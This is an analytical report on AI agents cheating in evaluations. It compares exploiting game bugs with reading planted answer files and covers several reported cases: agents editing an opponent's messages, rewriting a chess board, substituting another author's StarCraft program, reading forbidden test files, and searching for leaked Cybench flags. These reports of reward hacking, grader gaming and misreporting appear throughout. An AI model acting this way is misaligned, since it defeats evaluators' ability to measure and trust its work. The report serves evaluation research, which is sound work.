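Flaws and exposed answers also occur by accident. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a search through old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They call it "solution contamination" when a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and "grader gaming" when it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. In one accidental case at CAISI, agents found the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file.

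Logical bugs in games don't fully fit either category. In Tower of Hanoi, the program can score the result correctly but still accept illegal moves. The bugs in Wordle and Minesweeper reveal hidden information, as an answer file does, but the agent gets it by making a move that triggers the bug.

### What the agent has to do

| | Logical bug | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must find | A difference between the rules and the program | The location of a file |
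| Reasoning needed | Working out what the bug allows, and often planning a solution | Usually little more than copying |
| Action | A game move, which may use up a turn | A file command, which uses no turns |
| What the detector records | Triggering the bug | Opening the file |
| How designers remove it | Correct the code and test it again | Delete the file or put it out of reach |

An agent told to win in few turns can have a reason to prefer a bug to a planted answer. In Tower of Hanoi, the planted file contains the best sequence of moves. If that sequence follows the rules, an agent with seven disks still has to make 127 moves, although it doesn't have to work them out. An agent that uses the bug can finish in 13 moves but has to plan them itself.

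Some planted files also leave the agent work to do. In the terminal tasks of Roth and colleagues, agents opened a planted solution or test file in 359 of 2,183 completed runs, and in 137 of those they opened only the tests. A test shows the result the checker accepts, but the agent may still have to write a program that produces it.

Designers can delete an answer file without changing the game's rules or responses, but an agent may find the same answer elsewhere. CAISI found that o3, when asked to fix old bugs in open-source software, sometimes downloaded a newer version that already had the fixes. Correcting a bug in the game changes how the program handles moves, so designers also have to check that it still accepts legal ones.

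### What the detector records

The detector counts any agent that opens an answer file as having hacked the game, even if the agent opened answer.txt out of curiosity and then ignored the word inside. It does not count an agent that finds a bug but leaves it alone.

If agents found bugs and answer files equally often, the rate for answer files would be higher, because it also counts agents that read the file but don't use it.

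Accidental illegal moves have the opposite effect, because they raise the rate of bug use. An agent can also open a file without knowing what is in it, but it has to search through the files first.

An agent's report can help show how it used a file. In one terminal task, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full reference solution. In its final report, it disclosed this, said this was why its work matched the solution, and offered to start again without the file. The detector counts this run the same as one in which an agent copies the solution without mentioning it.

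### How often agents did each

Across the 12 models in the main comparison, the average hack rate was 34.8% for logical bugs and 12.7% for hidden answers. Every model except Grok 4.1 Fast had a higher rate for bugs. Grok's rates were 32% for bugs and 56.3% for hidden answers.

| Model | Hack rate, hidden answers | Bug rate minus answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | −24.3 points |
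| o3 | 29.1% | +5.9 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | +16.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | +38.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | +33.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | +18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | +34.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | +38.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | +28.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | +40.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | +36.0 |

The design called for 55 trajectories per model, five in each of the 11 games with a hidden answer. A result of 0 out of 55 has a 95% interval that extends to about 6.5%, so the three models at the bottom of the table rarely, if ever, opened answer files. But they triggered bugs in 28% to 40% of their trajectories. A model that rarely opens answer files may therefore still trigger bugs.

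To see whether models that open more answer files also exploit more bugs, we can calculate the correlation between the two rates. Let *x* be the difference between a model's answer rate and the average answer rate, and *y* the same difference for bugs:

*r* = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² × Σ*y*²) ≈ 12.7 / √(3,051 × 1,218) ≈ 0.01

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Leaving out only Grok 4.1 Fast raises the correlation to 0.13, and leaving out only Gemini 3.1 Pro lowers it to −0.13, so the lack of a strong correlation isn't due to a single unusual model.

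Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behavior in another. The correlation is consistent with this but can't establish it, because with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.58.

The bug rates are also too imprecise to show much of a relationship. If the trajectories were independent, real differences between models would account for only about a sixth of the variance in these rates. Even if the true rates were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation in a sample like this would be only about 0.4.

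Relying on a single average is still a mistake. Roth and colleagues also report each model's average over four kinds of exploit, two of which involve an opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 has the lowest average, 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5%. Their rates on bugs alone differ by only four points, which could easily be chance. The bug rate is a better guide to whether a model will exploit a faulty game, despite its large margin of error.

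In the terminal-task study too, the agents' ranking changed with the type of exploit. Roth and colleagues also gave four of their agents ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems whose tests contradict the written requirements, so an agent can pass only by violating the requirements. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the problems. GLM-5.2 cheated least often, although it had opened planted files more often than the other three. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, and rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences between models.

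### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The two averages cover different sets of games, with only Minesweeper, Sudoku and Wordle in both. The average for bugs also includes Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, while the average for answers includes eight other games, such as Hangman, Mastermind and Twenty Questions. Agents might open fewer answer files because they find some of these games easier to win honestly.

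The bugs and answers may also differ in how easy they are to find. In the main comparison, the answer file was one folder below the agent's starting point. In the published Wordle trace, the agent could open the source code without changing folders, and had good reason to if it wanted to understand the game. It could then learn about the bug from a comment in the code.

The 22-point gap is thus good evidence about these games as Roth and colleagues set them up, but weak evidence that agents generally prefer bugs to planted answers. In CAISI's records, the more common kind of cheating depended on the test. At least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, succeeded through solution contamination. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to attack a server through a specific known weakness, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded through grader gaming. Several models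 found loopholes in the same few tasks, and one model flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. These records come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

A fairer comparison is possible with the existing software. All five games with a bug also have a planted answer, so researchers could run the same models on those games with only one of the two available. They could then read the agents' reasoning to exclude accidental moves and files the agents opened but didn't use.

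### Six levels of concealment

Roth and colleagues tested how the hack rate changes when an answer is harder to find. They used Wordle with no logical bug and placed the answer file in six different ways:

| Level | Where the answer was |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the starting folder, with its location given in the prompt |
| 1 | In the starting folder, among irrelevant files |
| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with irrelevant files at every stage |
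| 4 | In a larger set of folders and files |
| 5 | As in level 4, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder |

Each of five models ran 30 times at each level, and the hack rate fell steadily as the answer became harder to reach. But Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run at level 0 and in none at any higher level, even though level 1 only required them to list the files in the folder where they started.

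This suggests that the two models didn't look for an answer, rather than that they found one and refused to use it. At level 0 the prompt tells every agent where the file is, so the hack rate there measures how often agents open a file they know about. But an agent could reasonably take being told the location as permission to read the file, so the 100% rate is weak evidence that these models would knowingly break a rule.

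We should expect a similar pattern with bugs, because an agent can't deliberately exploit a bug it hasn't found. Researchers could make a bug harder to find in stages by describing it in the prompt, then only in a code comment, then removing the comment, and finally withholding the code. The rate of exploitation might not fall to zero, since an agent can still make an illegal move by mistake, whereas it is far less likely to decrypt an answer by accident with a key from another folder.

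Hiding a bug may also be less effective if the agent can come across it during play. An agent that mistypes a word in Wordle might notice strange feedback, whereas a hidden answer file has no effect on the game until the agent opens it. No experiment has compared the two, so the results for answer files are not a reliable guide to how quickly agents would exploit bugs less as the bugs were hidden better.

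### Ten games in a row

The other experiment with only a hidden answer examined what agents do after their first hack. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 trajectories of ten Wordle games, with memory of the earlier games. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened the file in this setup.

Agents often played several games before they first opened the file, but after that they almost always opened it again in later games. The secret word changes between games, so the file is useful again in each one, and an agent that has found it once can remember where to look and reopen it with almost no effort. This explains the result more simply than calling hacking "addictive", as Roth and colleagues do.

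Some of the effect could also come from differences between trajectories. Suppose an agent opens the file in 90% of games in half of its trajectories and in 10% of games in the other half. Its overall rate is 50%. But among the trajectories in which it opens the file in the first game, nine in ten are of the 90% kind, so the chance that it opens the file in the second game is:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

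In this example, opening the file once doesn't affect later behavior, yet the rate after a hack is still much higher than the overall rate. Constant rates can't easily explain the whole result, because agents with a rate of 90% would usually open the file in the first game. The delay before the first hack fits better with agents discovering the file and then remembering it. Moving the file between games would show how much of the repetition depends on remembering its location.

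An agent that understands a logical bug can probably reuse it too. The padding in Wordle works the same way whatever the secret word is, and swapping tiles works on any board of the 15-puzzle. Repeated use may be less automatic than with an answer file, though, because a short guess uses a turn and an illegal swap still requires a plan. An agent might also win an easy game without using the bug.

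Roth and colleagues have the data to check this, since every trajectory with a bug in their main comparison consisted of three games, with the agent's memory kept between games. They could calculate how often an agent that used the bug in the first game used it again.

They also argue that repeated hacks are unlikely to be accidents. This argument is stronger for answer files than for bugs. An agent may open an unfamiliar file out of curiosity, but after that it knows what the file contains. An agent that misunderstands a rule, however, can make the same mistake in every game, especially if the program keeps accepting it.

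### Rejecting the bug but looking for the answer

In the Wordle trace where Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to submit a short guess, it went on to look for the stored secret word.

An agent might treat these two actions differently because the written rules forbid only the short guess. Roth and colleagues deliberately left the status of other files unclear, because real instructions rarely list every permitted action. An agent that interprets the rules literally could therefore refuse to use the bug but still look up the answer, which would defeat the purpose of the game just as completely.

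By refusing to use the bug, the model may have given up a better chance of winning, even on its last guess. Its nine candidates all fitted the pattern _LA_E, and four of them, such as BLADE, begin with B. If the program pads a short guess before it checks for a win, submitting "b" would have won if the answer was any of those four. If all nine candidates were equally likely, that is a 4 in 9 chance, compared with 1 in 9 for an ordinary guess. The model chose instead to look for the stored word, a shortcut that the rules did not mention. This was also the more valuable shortcut, because finding the word would have guaranteed a win without using a turn.

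This trace is evidence that an agent can treat the two exploits differently within a single game, but it does not establish a general preference. In another trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided to use the same padding, and its average rates for bugs and answer files are almost equal, at 8% and 7.2%.

### Reading and editing an opponent's instructions

The two-player games have no logical bugs or answer files. They include one file with both players' private instructions and another whose contents the program adds to what the opponent sees each turn. An agent can write to the second file to give its opponent false information or new orders.

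On average, agents read the opponent's private instructions in 17.5% of trajectories and edited the opponent's messages in 3.8%. GLM-5.1 read the instructions most often, in 60% of trajectories. Gemini 3.1 Pro edited messages most often, in 31.4% of trajectories, while no other model exceeded 5.7%. Gemini also read the instructions in 34.3% of trajectories, so its low rate on logical bugs does not reflect a general reluctance to exploit environments.

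In two traces, Gemini played a game where players negotiate how to split two dollars. In one, it learned from the private file that its opponent needed only 50 cents for a bus fare, and decided to offer exactly that. In the other, it planned to write a message ordering the opponent to accept any offer, even nothing.

Some agents may have come across these files during a legitimate search. According to the prompt, the filesystem contains summaries of previous matches, and by default the private files were in a subfolder near them. Opening the instructions is therefore weaker evidence of intent to cheat than writing false messages to an opponent.

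In three of the games, Roth and colleagues also varied the description of the opponent from very weak to cutting-edge. For most models, this changed the hack rate by less than one standard error.

### Changing the board and borrowing a player

An agent can also win unfairly without exploiting a bug or reading an answer. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) describes chess agents that had access to the game's code. Some of them altered the stored position to give themselves a winning board. This can happen even when the code for chess moves is correct, because the agent can write to data the game relies on. Designers can prevent it by storing the position where the agent can't change it, or detect it by replaying the recorded moves and comparing the result with the stored board. The models in that study are now several generations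 old, so its rates are a poor guide to how often current models do this.

Kotzer (2026) describes another case in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*. In the StarSkirmish competition, each language model has an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War. When GPT-6 Astra's program was struggling on October 2, 2026, Astra reportedly downloaded Stardust, a leading program written by Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen, and entered it in place of its own.

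The account relies on social media posts by organizer Kai McPheeters and a viewer. The viewer described Astra as "frustrated", which is an interpretation of its behavior. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue, and a few hours later reported that it could beat top-tier programs.

Stardust could defeat opponents under the ordinary rules of StarCraft, without exploiting a bug. But any wins would have measured Nielsen's work rather than Astra's ability to write a program. Checking every move for legality would not have revealed the substitution, so the organizer needed to know where the code came from.

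## Whether using a flaw counts as cheating

Few people would defend entering someone else's program in a programming contest. A short guess in the altered Wordle is harder to judge, because the agent submits it as a move in the game and the code accepts it. Whether this is cheating depends partly on whether the instructions or the code set the rules.

Whether an agent cheated is also a separate question from whether its win is valid. An agent that puts a large disk on a small one by mistake hasn't cheated, but it hasn't solved Tower of Hanoi, which forbids that move.

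### Written rules and working code

In the philosophy of sport, formalism is the view that a game's rules define it, so anyone who breaks them isn't playing that game at all. On this view, a four-letter guess isn't a Wordle move, even if the program accepts it. Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* describes the philosopher Fred D'Agostino's objection that if cheaters aren't playing the game, it makes little sense to penalize them within it. This objection matters less to an experimenter, who only has to decide whether to count the win.

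If the code counts as the rules, formalism leads to the opposite conclusion, because it then permits everything the program accepts. Scully-Blaker, in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, calls the code a game's explicit rules. Implicit rules are the ones players assume, such as that walls are solid, so a player who walks through a wall breaks only an implicit rule.

Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, compares code to the laws of physics. Dick Fosbury changed the high jump with a technique that used those laws in a way other jumpers hadn't considered. Physics determines whether a jump is possible but doesn't forbid it, and Hemmingsen argues that the same is true of code and glitches.

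This is a good defense of the Q*bert agent, which had no instructions, but a weaker one of an agent whose prompt states the rules. Hemmingsen also defends glitches only within speedrunning, a separate game that players have built on top of the original. The original designers' view of cheating is irrelevant there. That defense doesn't apply to an agent told to play Wordle unless someone has also told it that it is playing a different game.

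### Speedrunning categories

Speedrunners compete under agreed criteria. Fujinuma and colleagues note that these may or may not allow glitches. Each set of criteria is a category with its own records. In the Any% category, players only have to reach the ending and can take the shortest route.

Hemmingsen describes how players of *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* found a glitch that makes the game jump to a different part of its code and show the closing credits. The Any% record soon fell from about 53 minutes to 12. The community kept the new records and created a second category that bans the glitch, for players who enjoyed the longer race, so whether a run may use it depends on the category. Similarly, breaststroke became a separate swimming event after the front crawl proved faster.

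Speedrunning categories that allow glitches still forbid players to alter the code, use outside tools to watch values in the game's memory, or present spliced recordings as a single run. Applied to text games, these rules would allow a short guess in Wordle, since the agent makes it through ordinary play. They would probably forbid opening answer.txt, which is much like reading the game's memory with an outside tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite choice in the trace where it refused to submit a short guess and searched for the stored word.

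Speedrunners also may not use cheat codes, which are secret commands that programmers put in a game. Hemmingsen argues that cheat codes are banned because speedrunning is mainly about subverting the programmers' intentions, and a cheat code does what they intended. A planted bug is hard to classify under this argument, because the experimenters wrote it on purpose but want the agent to take it for a mistake.

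Categories without glitches are harder to define. Ricksand adopts a distinction between a glitch, where an unintended mechanic has an unintended result, and an exploit, where a mechanic works as intended but has an unintended result. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a character who dies reappears at a set location, so runners sometimes die on purpose to avoid walking there. This is an exploit in Ricksand's narrow sense, as is stepping back and forth for points in Boat Race. The bugs in the altered TextArena games are glitches.

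The *Ocarina of Time* community votes on which techniques to allow in its glitchless category and publishes the list. Hemmingsen knows of no category that excludes every glitch. In *The Elder Scrolls III: Morrowind*, a game with nearly 450 quests, the "No Major Glitches" record was 4 minutes and 56 seconds when Hemmingsen wrote.

Players can therefore compete fairly without agreeing on what a glitch is, as long as everyone knows which category they are in. An experimenter could likewise tell an agent which category it is in. The prompt "win in any way the program accepts" would create an Any% version of Wordle, in which a short guess would be legitimate.

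### Ingenuity and the designers' intention

*Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind essay by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, compares two surprising solutions. A robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which astonished experts and helped AlphaGo win the game.

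Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same kind of ingenuity can produce desirable or undesirable solutions, depending on how well the designers specified what they wanted. Finding a loophole is a good sign when researchers use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can maximize a score, but it is a problem when they want an agent to stack blocks. They place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them.

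When a game has written rules, they determine whether a move is allowed, however ingenious it is. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalling that Go players learn to make a certain kind of move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which broke a convention but not the rules of Go. A guess with too few letters in Wordle can be just as ingenious, but it breaks the rules.

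### A loophole in an airline's policy

Written rules don't settle every case, because an agent can follow their wording while defeating their purpose. Anthropic found an example in November 2025 when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In the airline section, the model's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the scoring rubric counted refusing such requests as the correct response.

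The model found two ways around the policy:

- It canceled the booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a modification.
- It upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights, which the policy also allowed for that cabin. It could then move the passenger back to basic economy.

Anthropic described this behavior in two ways. In its launch announcement, quoted in the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), it called the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution. In the system card, a document about the model's tests, it wrote that the model had exploited loopholes and followed the letter rather than the spirit of its instructions.

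Both descriptions are reasonable. A passenger who pays for a higher cabin has bought a ticket that allows changes. But this is a much weaker defense of the agent if it then moves the passenger back to basic economy, because the upgrade served only to get around the ban.

The model also lost points for its solution in the airline test, so it wasn't gaming the score. The written policy permitted the solution, but the rubric marked it as wrong. A correct program can apply such a rubric exactly as its designers intended and still penalize an answer that a reasonable reader would accept. In the altered Wordle, by contrast, the written rules forbid a move that helps the agent win.

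When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic also corrected the airline tests. On the corrected version, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 77.4%. The corrections covered other errors too, so these gains don't measure the effect of the loopholes alone. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the earlier benchmark, including contradictory policies and incorrect answer keys.

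### What the TextArena prompts forbid

Roth and colleagues published a Wordle prompt that includes the instruction "You should submit 5-letters length words as your guesses." A shorter guess therefore breaks a stated rule, even though the program accepts it.

Roth and colleagues did not explicitly tell agents to follow the rules in the single-player prompt template, which they used for the games with logical bugs. They write that their leaderboard prompts include this instruction, and the two-player template does, but the two-player games have no logical bugs. In the Wordle example, the agent receives the rules along with an instruction to "win as much as possible". Most people would assume that the rules of a game are binding, so a short guess is still a violation, but an agent that submits one has not disobeyed an explicit instruction to follow them.

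The Minesweeper case is less clear. In many computer versions, choosing an open cell does nothing, but in the altered game it reveals the mines. An agent could therefore reveal them innocently, and would then have to ignore what it had seen to play fairly. Few people would expect it to do so without an instruction, although deliberately repeating the trick in the next game is harder to defend.

The prompt provides file commands and doesn't restrict which files an agent may read. An agent could easily take this as permission to read any of them, so reading the source code is not cheating in itself, but using a bug found there to break a stated rule is a separate decision.

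The later terminal tasks have a similar ambiguity. Roth and colleagues put a note in the folder of planted solutions and tests, and they say it indicates that agents should not explore the folder. But the text they reproduce only explains that the files are there to validate the tasks, so an agent has to infer that it should stay out.

Most of the agents nearly stopped opening these files once the prompt specifically forbade it. They may have previously thought it was allowed, or they may have known it was unwelcome and avoided it only when the ban was specific. An agent can also decide for itself what counts as cheating. In one trace, after a warning about an information leak, Claude Opus 5 consulted the reference solution for cracking a password, reasoning that learning the intended method was different from taking the leaked answer.

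### Deliberate use or accident

Ricksand quotes a definition from the philosophy of sport, in which a cheater intentionally breaks the rules as the participants understand them, to gain an advantage, while trying to avoid detection. By this definition, an agent that uses a bug and openly reports it has not cheated. Many people would call some acts cheating even if they weren't concealed, but it is hard to call an honest mistake cheating. The TextArena detector can record a forbidden move, but it can't establish whether the agent meant to break the rules or tried to hide it.

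Roth and colleagues compare the problem to a child who hears the rules of Tower of Hanoi and still puts a larger disk on a smaller one. They give two reasons to think agents usually exploit flaws deliberately.

Their first reason is that models often describe the exploit before using it. In Tower of Hanoi, o3 reasoned, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily." This is strong evidence for that run, because the model mentions both the rules and its plan to ignore them. Another model called the padding in Wordle a "cheat mechanism", which is weaker evidence because the phrase could describe a feature the programmer included to help players, like a cheat code.

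Models have also recognized their own shortcuts outside these games. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher but imported the key directly. In its reasoning, the agent called this cheating and noted that it had to fix the solution, but it submitted the solution anyway and scored zero. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that models disavow such strategies when asked. These models apparently understood what users wanted, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for their behavior.

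The TextArena traces are selected examples, however, so we can't use them to estimate how often exploitation is deliberate. Their appendix includes eight in which a model considers using or plans to use a logical bug: five from Claude Sonnet 4.6, two from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from o3. The rates in the main comparison imply about 100 trajectories with an exploited bug, spread across all 12 models. A random sample of these would be more informative. If reviewers read 30 and judged 24 to be deliberate, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 90%.

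The second reason is that agents repeat their exploits, but with a bug, repetition doesn't rule out a misunderstood rule.

The pattern of illegal moves would be better evidence. The shortest solution to the altered seven-disk Tower of Hanoi has five illegal moves in a row. If an agent made illegal moves by mistake on one turn in five, and these mistakes were independent, any given series of five turns would all be illegal with probability:

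0.2⁵ = 0.00032

That is about once in 3,000 attempts, so an agent that follows this solution is almost certainly not making random slips. It could still have misunderstood the size rule. Researchers could check this by asking it to state the rule before it plays.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also open files out of curiosity. Curiosity doesn't explain why an agent would then use the contents. In one terminal task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions not to open test files. It wrote that it had "accidentally" read one, but it then deliberately used a value from it.

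Researchers could estimate how many uses of a bug are accidental by giving the same agents a version of the game without it. The same detector would record illegal attempts in both versions, even though the correct version would reject them. Suppose agents attempted an illegal move in 40% of trajectories with the bug and 10% without it. Both versions respond identically until the first illegal attempt, so with enough trajectories to rule out chance, the 30-point difference would have to come from agents that had read the faulty code.

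This comparison would still miss some deliberate use. In the 15-puzzle trace, the model's first illegal swap may have been a mistake, but the model then recalled that the program had accepted it and chose to make more. Such an agent would make its first illegal attempt in either version, so the comparison would count its use of the flaw as accidental. Researchers would have to look separately at what agents do after the program accepts an illegal move.

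## What exploitable flaws do to win rates

A win through a bug counts toward the win rate like any other win, whether the agent triggered the bug on purpose or by mistake. How much this distorts the rate depends on how many games the agent won through bugs and how many of those it would have won without them.

Let *h* be the share of games in which the agent triggered an exploit, *w*₁ its win rate in those games, and *w*₀ its win rate in all the others. The observed win rate is:

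*W* = (1 − *h*)·*w*₀ + *h*·*w*₁

The hack-free win rate, *w*₀, looks like a measure of honest skill because it leaves out every game in which the agent used the bug. But experimenters usually want the patched win rate, which is the share of games the same agent would win if someone fixed the bug. Let *q* be the share of the hacked games that it would win in the fixed version. If the fix makes no difference to the other games, the patched win rate is:

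*P* = (1 − *h*)·*w*₀ + *h*·*q*

The bug therefore inflates the observed rate by *h*·(*w*₁ − *q*). A detector can measure *h*, *w*₀ and *w*₁, but not *q*, because the agent never played the affected games without the bug.

Treating the hack-free rate as the patched rate means assuming that the agent would have won the hacked games as often as the others. The error is:

*w*₀ − *P* = *h*·(*w*₀ − *q*)

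### Why the hack-free games are easier

Suppose an agent plays 100 games. Without using bugs, it would win 90% of the 50 easy games and 20% of the 50 hard ones. But it uses a bug in 30 of the hard games and wins all 30.

| Games | Number | Wins | Wins if the bug is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no hack | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Hard, no hack | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard, hacked | 30 | 30 | 6 |

These results give four different rates:

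| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 79 / 100 | 79% |
| Hack-free | 49 / 70 | 70% |
| Hacked wins counted as losses | 49 / 100 | 49% |
| Patched | 55 / 100 | 55% |

The win rate in games without a hack is 15 points too high because easy games make up 71% of those games but only half of the full set. Counting hacked wins as losses makes the rate six points too low because the agent would have won six of those games without hacking.

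The hack-free rate can also underestimate the patched rate. If the agent had used the bug in 30 easy games instead, it would have won 28 of the remaining 70, a hack-free rate of 40%, while the patched rate would still be 55%. In the difficulty experiment, most agents hacked harder games more often, so an overestimate is more likely in games like these.

Even if all the games are equally hard, the agent can create the same bias by using the bug when it is losing. Suppose it has an even chance of winning each game without the bug, and uses the bug in half of the games it would otherwise lose. Of 100 games, 75 have no hack, and it wins 50 of those. The hack-free win rate is 67%, although the patched win rate is 50%. In one 15-puzzle trace that Roth and colleagues published, the model decided to rely on illegal swaps when it had eight turns left.

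A researcher who looks only at hack-free games can be misled by selection bias. One scenario in *CausalGame* tests whether agents can recognize this bias. The agent designs drones but sees records only of those that survived. Enemies are less likely to detect a drone with a broken antenna, so broken antennas are common among the survivors, and an agent may wrongly conclude that it should strengthen the antenna. Across the benchmark's tests of selection bias, balanced samples raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%.

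### Win rates in the altered TextArena games

In the five TextArena games with a logical bug, the average hack-free win rate across the 12 models was 55.8%. Individual models ranged from 37% for Gemma 4 31B to 71% for o3. Each model was meant to play 75 games, so each rate has a standard error of about six points or more, and o3's four-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 could easily be chance.

The models' rates may also reflect different mixes of games. Roth and colleagues define the hack-free rate separately for each game environment. An agent that used the bug every time it played Sudoku would have no hack-free rate for Sudoku, and its average would include only the other four games.

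Roth and colleagues compared win rates with and without hacks in three environments for each type of exploit. Reading a hidden answer consistently improved the win rate. Exploiting bugs clearly raised it in some games but had a weak or inconsistent effect in others.

This comparison doesn't measure how much a bug helped. In the worked example, the agent won all of its hacked games and 70% of the others, a difference of 30 points. But it would have won only 20% of the hacked games without the bug, so the bug raised its win rate in those games by 80 points. A useful bug can even appear harmful. If the agent had won only half of the hacked games, its win rate in them would have been 20 points lower than in the others, even though the bug would have raised it from 20% to 50%.

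The comparison also mixes games and trajectories. Roth and colleagues describe the figure for hacked play as the win rate in trajectories where the agent triggered an exploit. If they counted every game in those trajectories, some of the wins and losses came from honest play.

### Using a bug and still losing

An agent that reads the secret word in Wordle only has to type it in, whereas one that uses a bug may still have to solve much of the game. In Tower of Hanoi, it still has to put the disks in the right order, and in the 15-puzzle, it has to plan its swaps. An agent with eight turns left can lose the 15-puzzle even if every swap it makes is good.

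The agent may also use the bug too late, as with a short guess on the last turn of Wordle, or trigger it by mistake and gain nothing. The detector still records a hack in these games, which lowers *w*₁ and makes the bug look less useful than it would be to an agent that understood it and used it in time.

### Why the published rates do not give the observed win rate

The observed win rate depends on the share of games that are hacked, but the published hack rate is the share of three-game trajectories that contain at least one hack.

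Two hypothetical agents each play ten trajectories of three games. Both hack in four trajectories, win every hacked game, and win half of the others. The first hacks one game in each of those four trajectories and wins 17 of its 30 games, or 57%. The second hacks all three games each time and wins 21, or 70%. Both agents have the same published hack rate of 40% and the same hack-free win rate of 50%.

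The published table also omits the win rate in hacked games. The ranges below allow for every possible value of that rate and every possible number of hacked games per hacked trajectory. They are approximate because they treat the five environments as one.

| Model | Hack-free win rate | Possible observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 71% | 46–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 43–79% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 47–75% |
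| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 38–78% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 62% | 37–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 57–65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 39–67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50% | 34–66% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48% | 29–69% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 46% | 26–70% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44% | 22–72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37% | 24–60% |

The patched win rate has the same range, because *q* can also be anything from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a narrow range because it rarely triggered a bug. For GPT-5.4 mini, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.6-Plus, the published figures are consistent with winning either a third or two-thirds of the games.

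The hack-free win rate is the average of separate rates for the first, second and third games of a trajectory, so it can differ from the overall share of hack-free games won. If agents hack more often in later games, fewer third games than first games are hack-free, and each hack-free third game therefore has more weight in the average than each hack-free first game.

The number of games with a hack, the number without one, and the number of wins in each group would be enough to calculate the observed rate for each environment and model.

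### A cybersecurity test with all the counts

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) provides these counts for a test outside games. Researchers at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty challenges from the Cybench hacking exercises. In each challenge, the agent has to find a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness that the designers put there on purpose. Cheating meant searching the web for a published solution or looking for the flag in the test's own files.

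Each model attempted every challenge once under each of three prompts. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every run for cheating, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. With the prompt that didn't mention cheating, the 506 runs ended as follows:

| | Passed | Did not pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheating | 132 | 207 | 339 |
| Cheating | 78 | 89 | 167 |
| Total | 210 | 296 | 506 |

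Agents cheated in 167 of 506 runs, so *h* is 33.0%. They passed 38.9% of the runs without cheating (*w*₀) and 46.7% of the runs with it (*w*₁). This gives the observed pass rate:

0.670 × 0.389 + 0.330 × 0.467 ≈ 0.415

Kouremetis and colleagues compare this 41.5% with a "solve rate" of 26.1%, which is the 132 honest passes divided by all 506 runs. The solve rate counts every run with cheating as a failure, so it corresponds to the 49% in the worked example, not to the hack-free rate.

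They attribute the whole gap of about 15 points to cheating. This is correct as a count of cheated passes, but the models could have passed more than 26.1% of the runs without cheating. The 26.1% solve rate assumes that the models would have failed all 167 runs in which they cheated. If they would have passed all of them, the rate would be 59.1%.

The other two prompts help narrow this range. The solve rate rose to 36.0% when the prompt told agents to solve the challenge legitimately, and to 34.4% when it listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. This is good evidence that models had cheated on challenges they could solve, although an instruction to work honestly may also have encouraged them to try harder.

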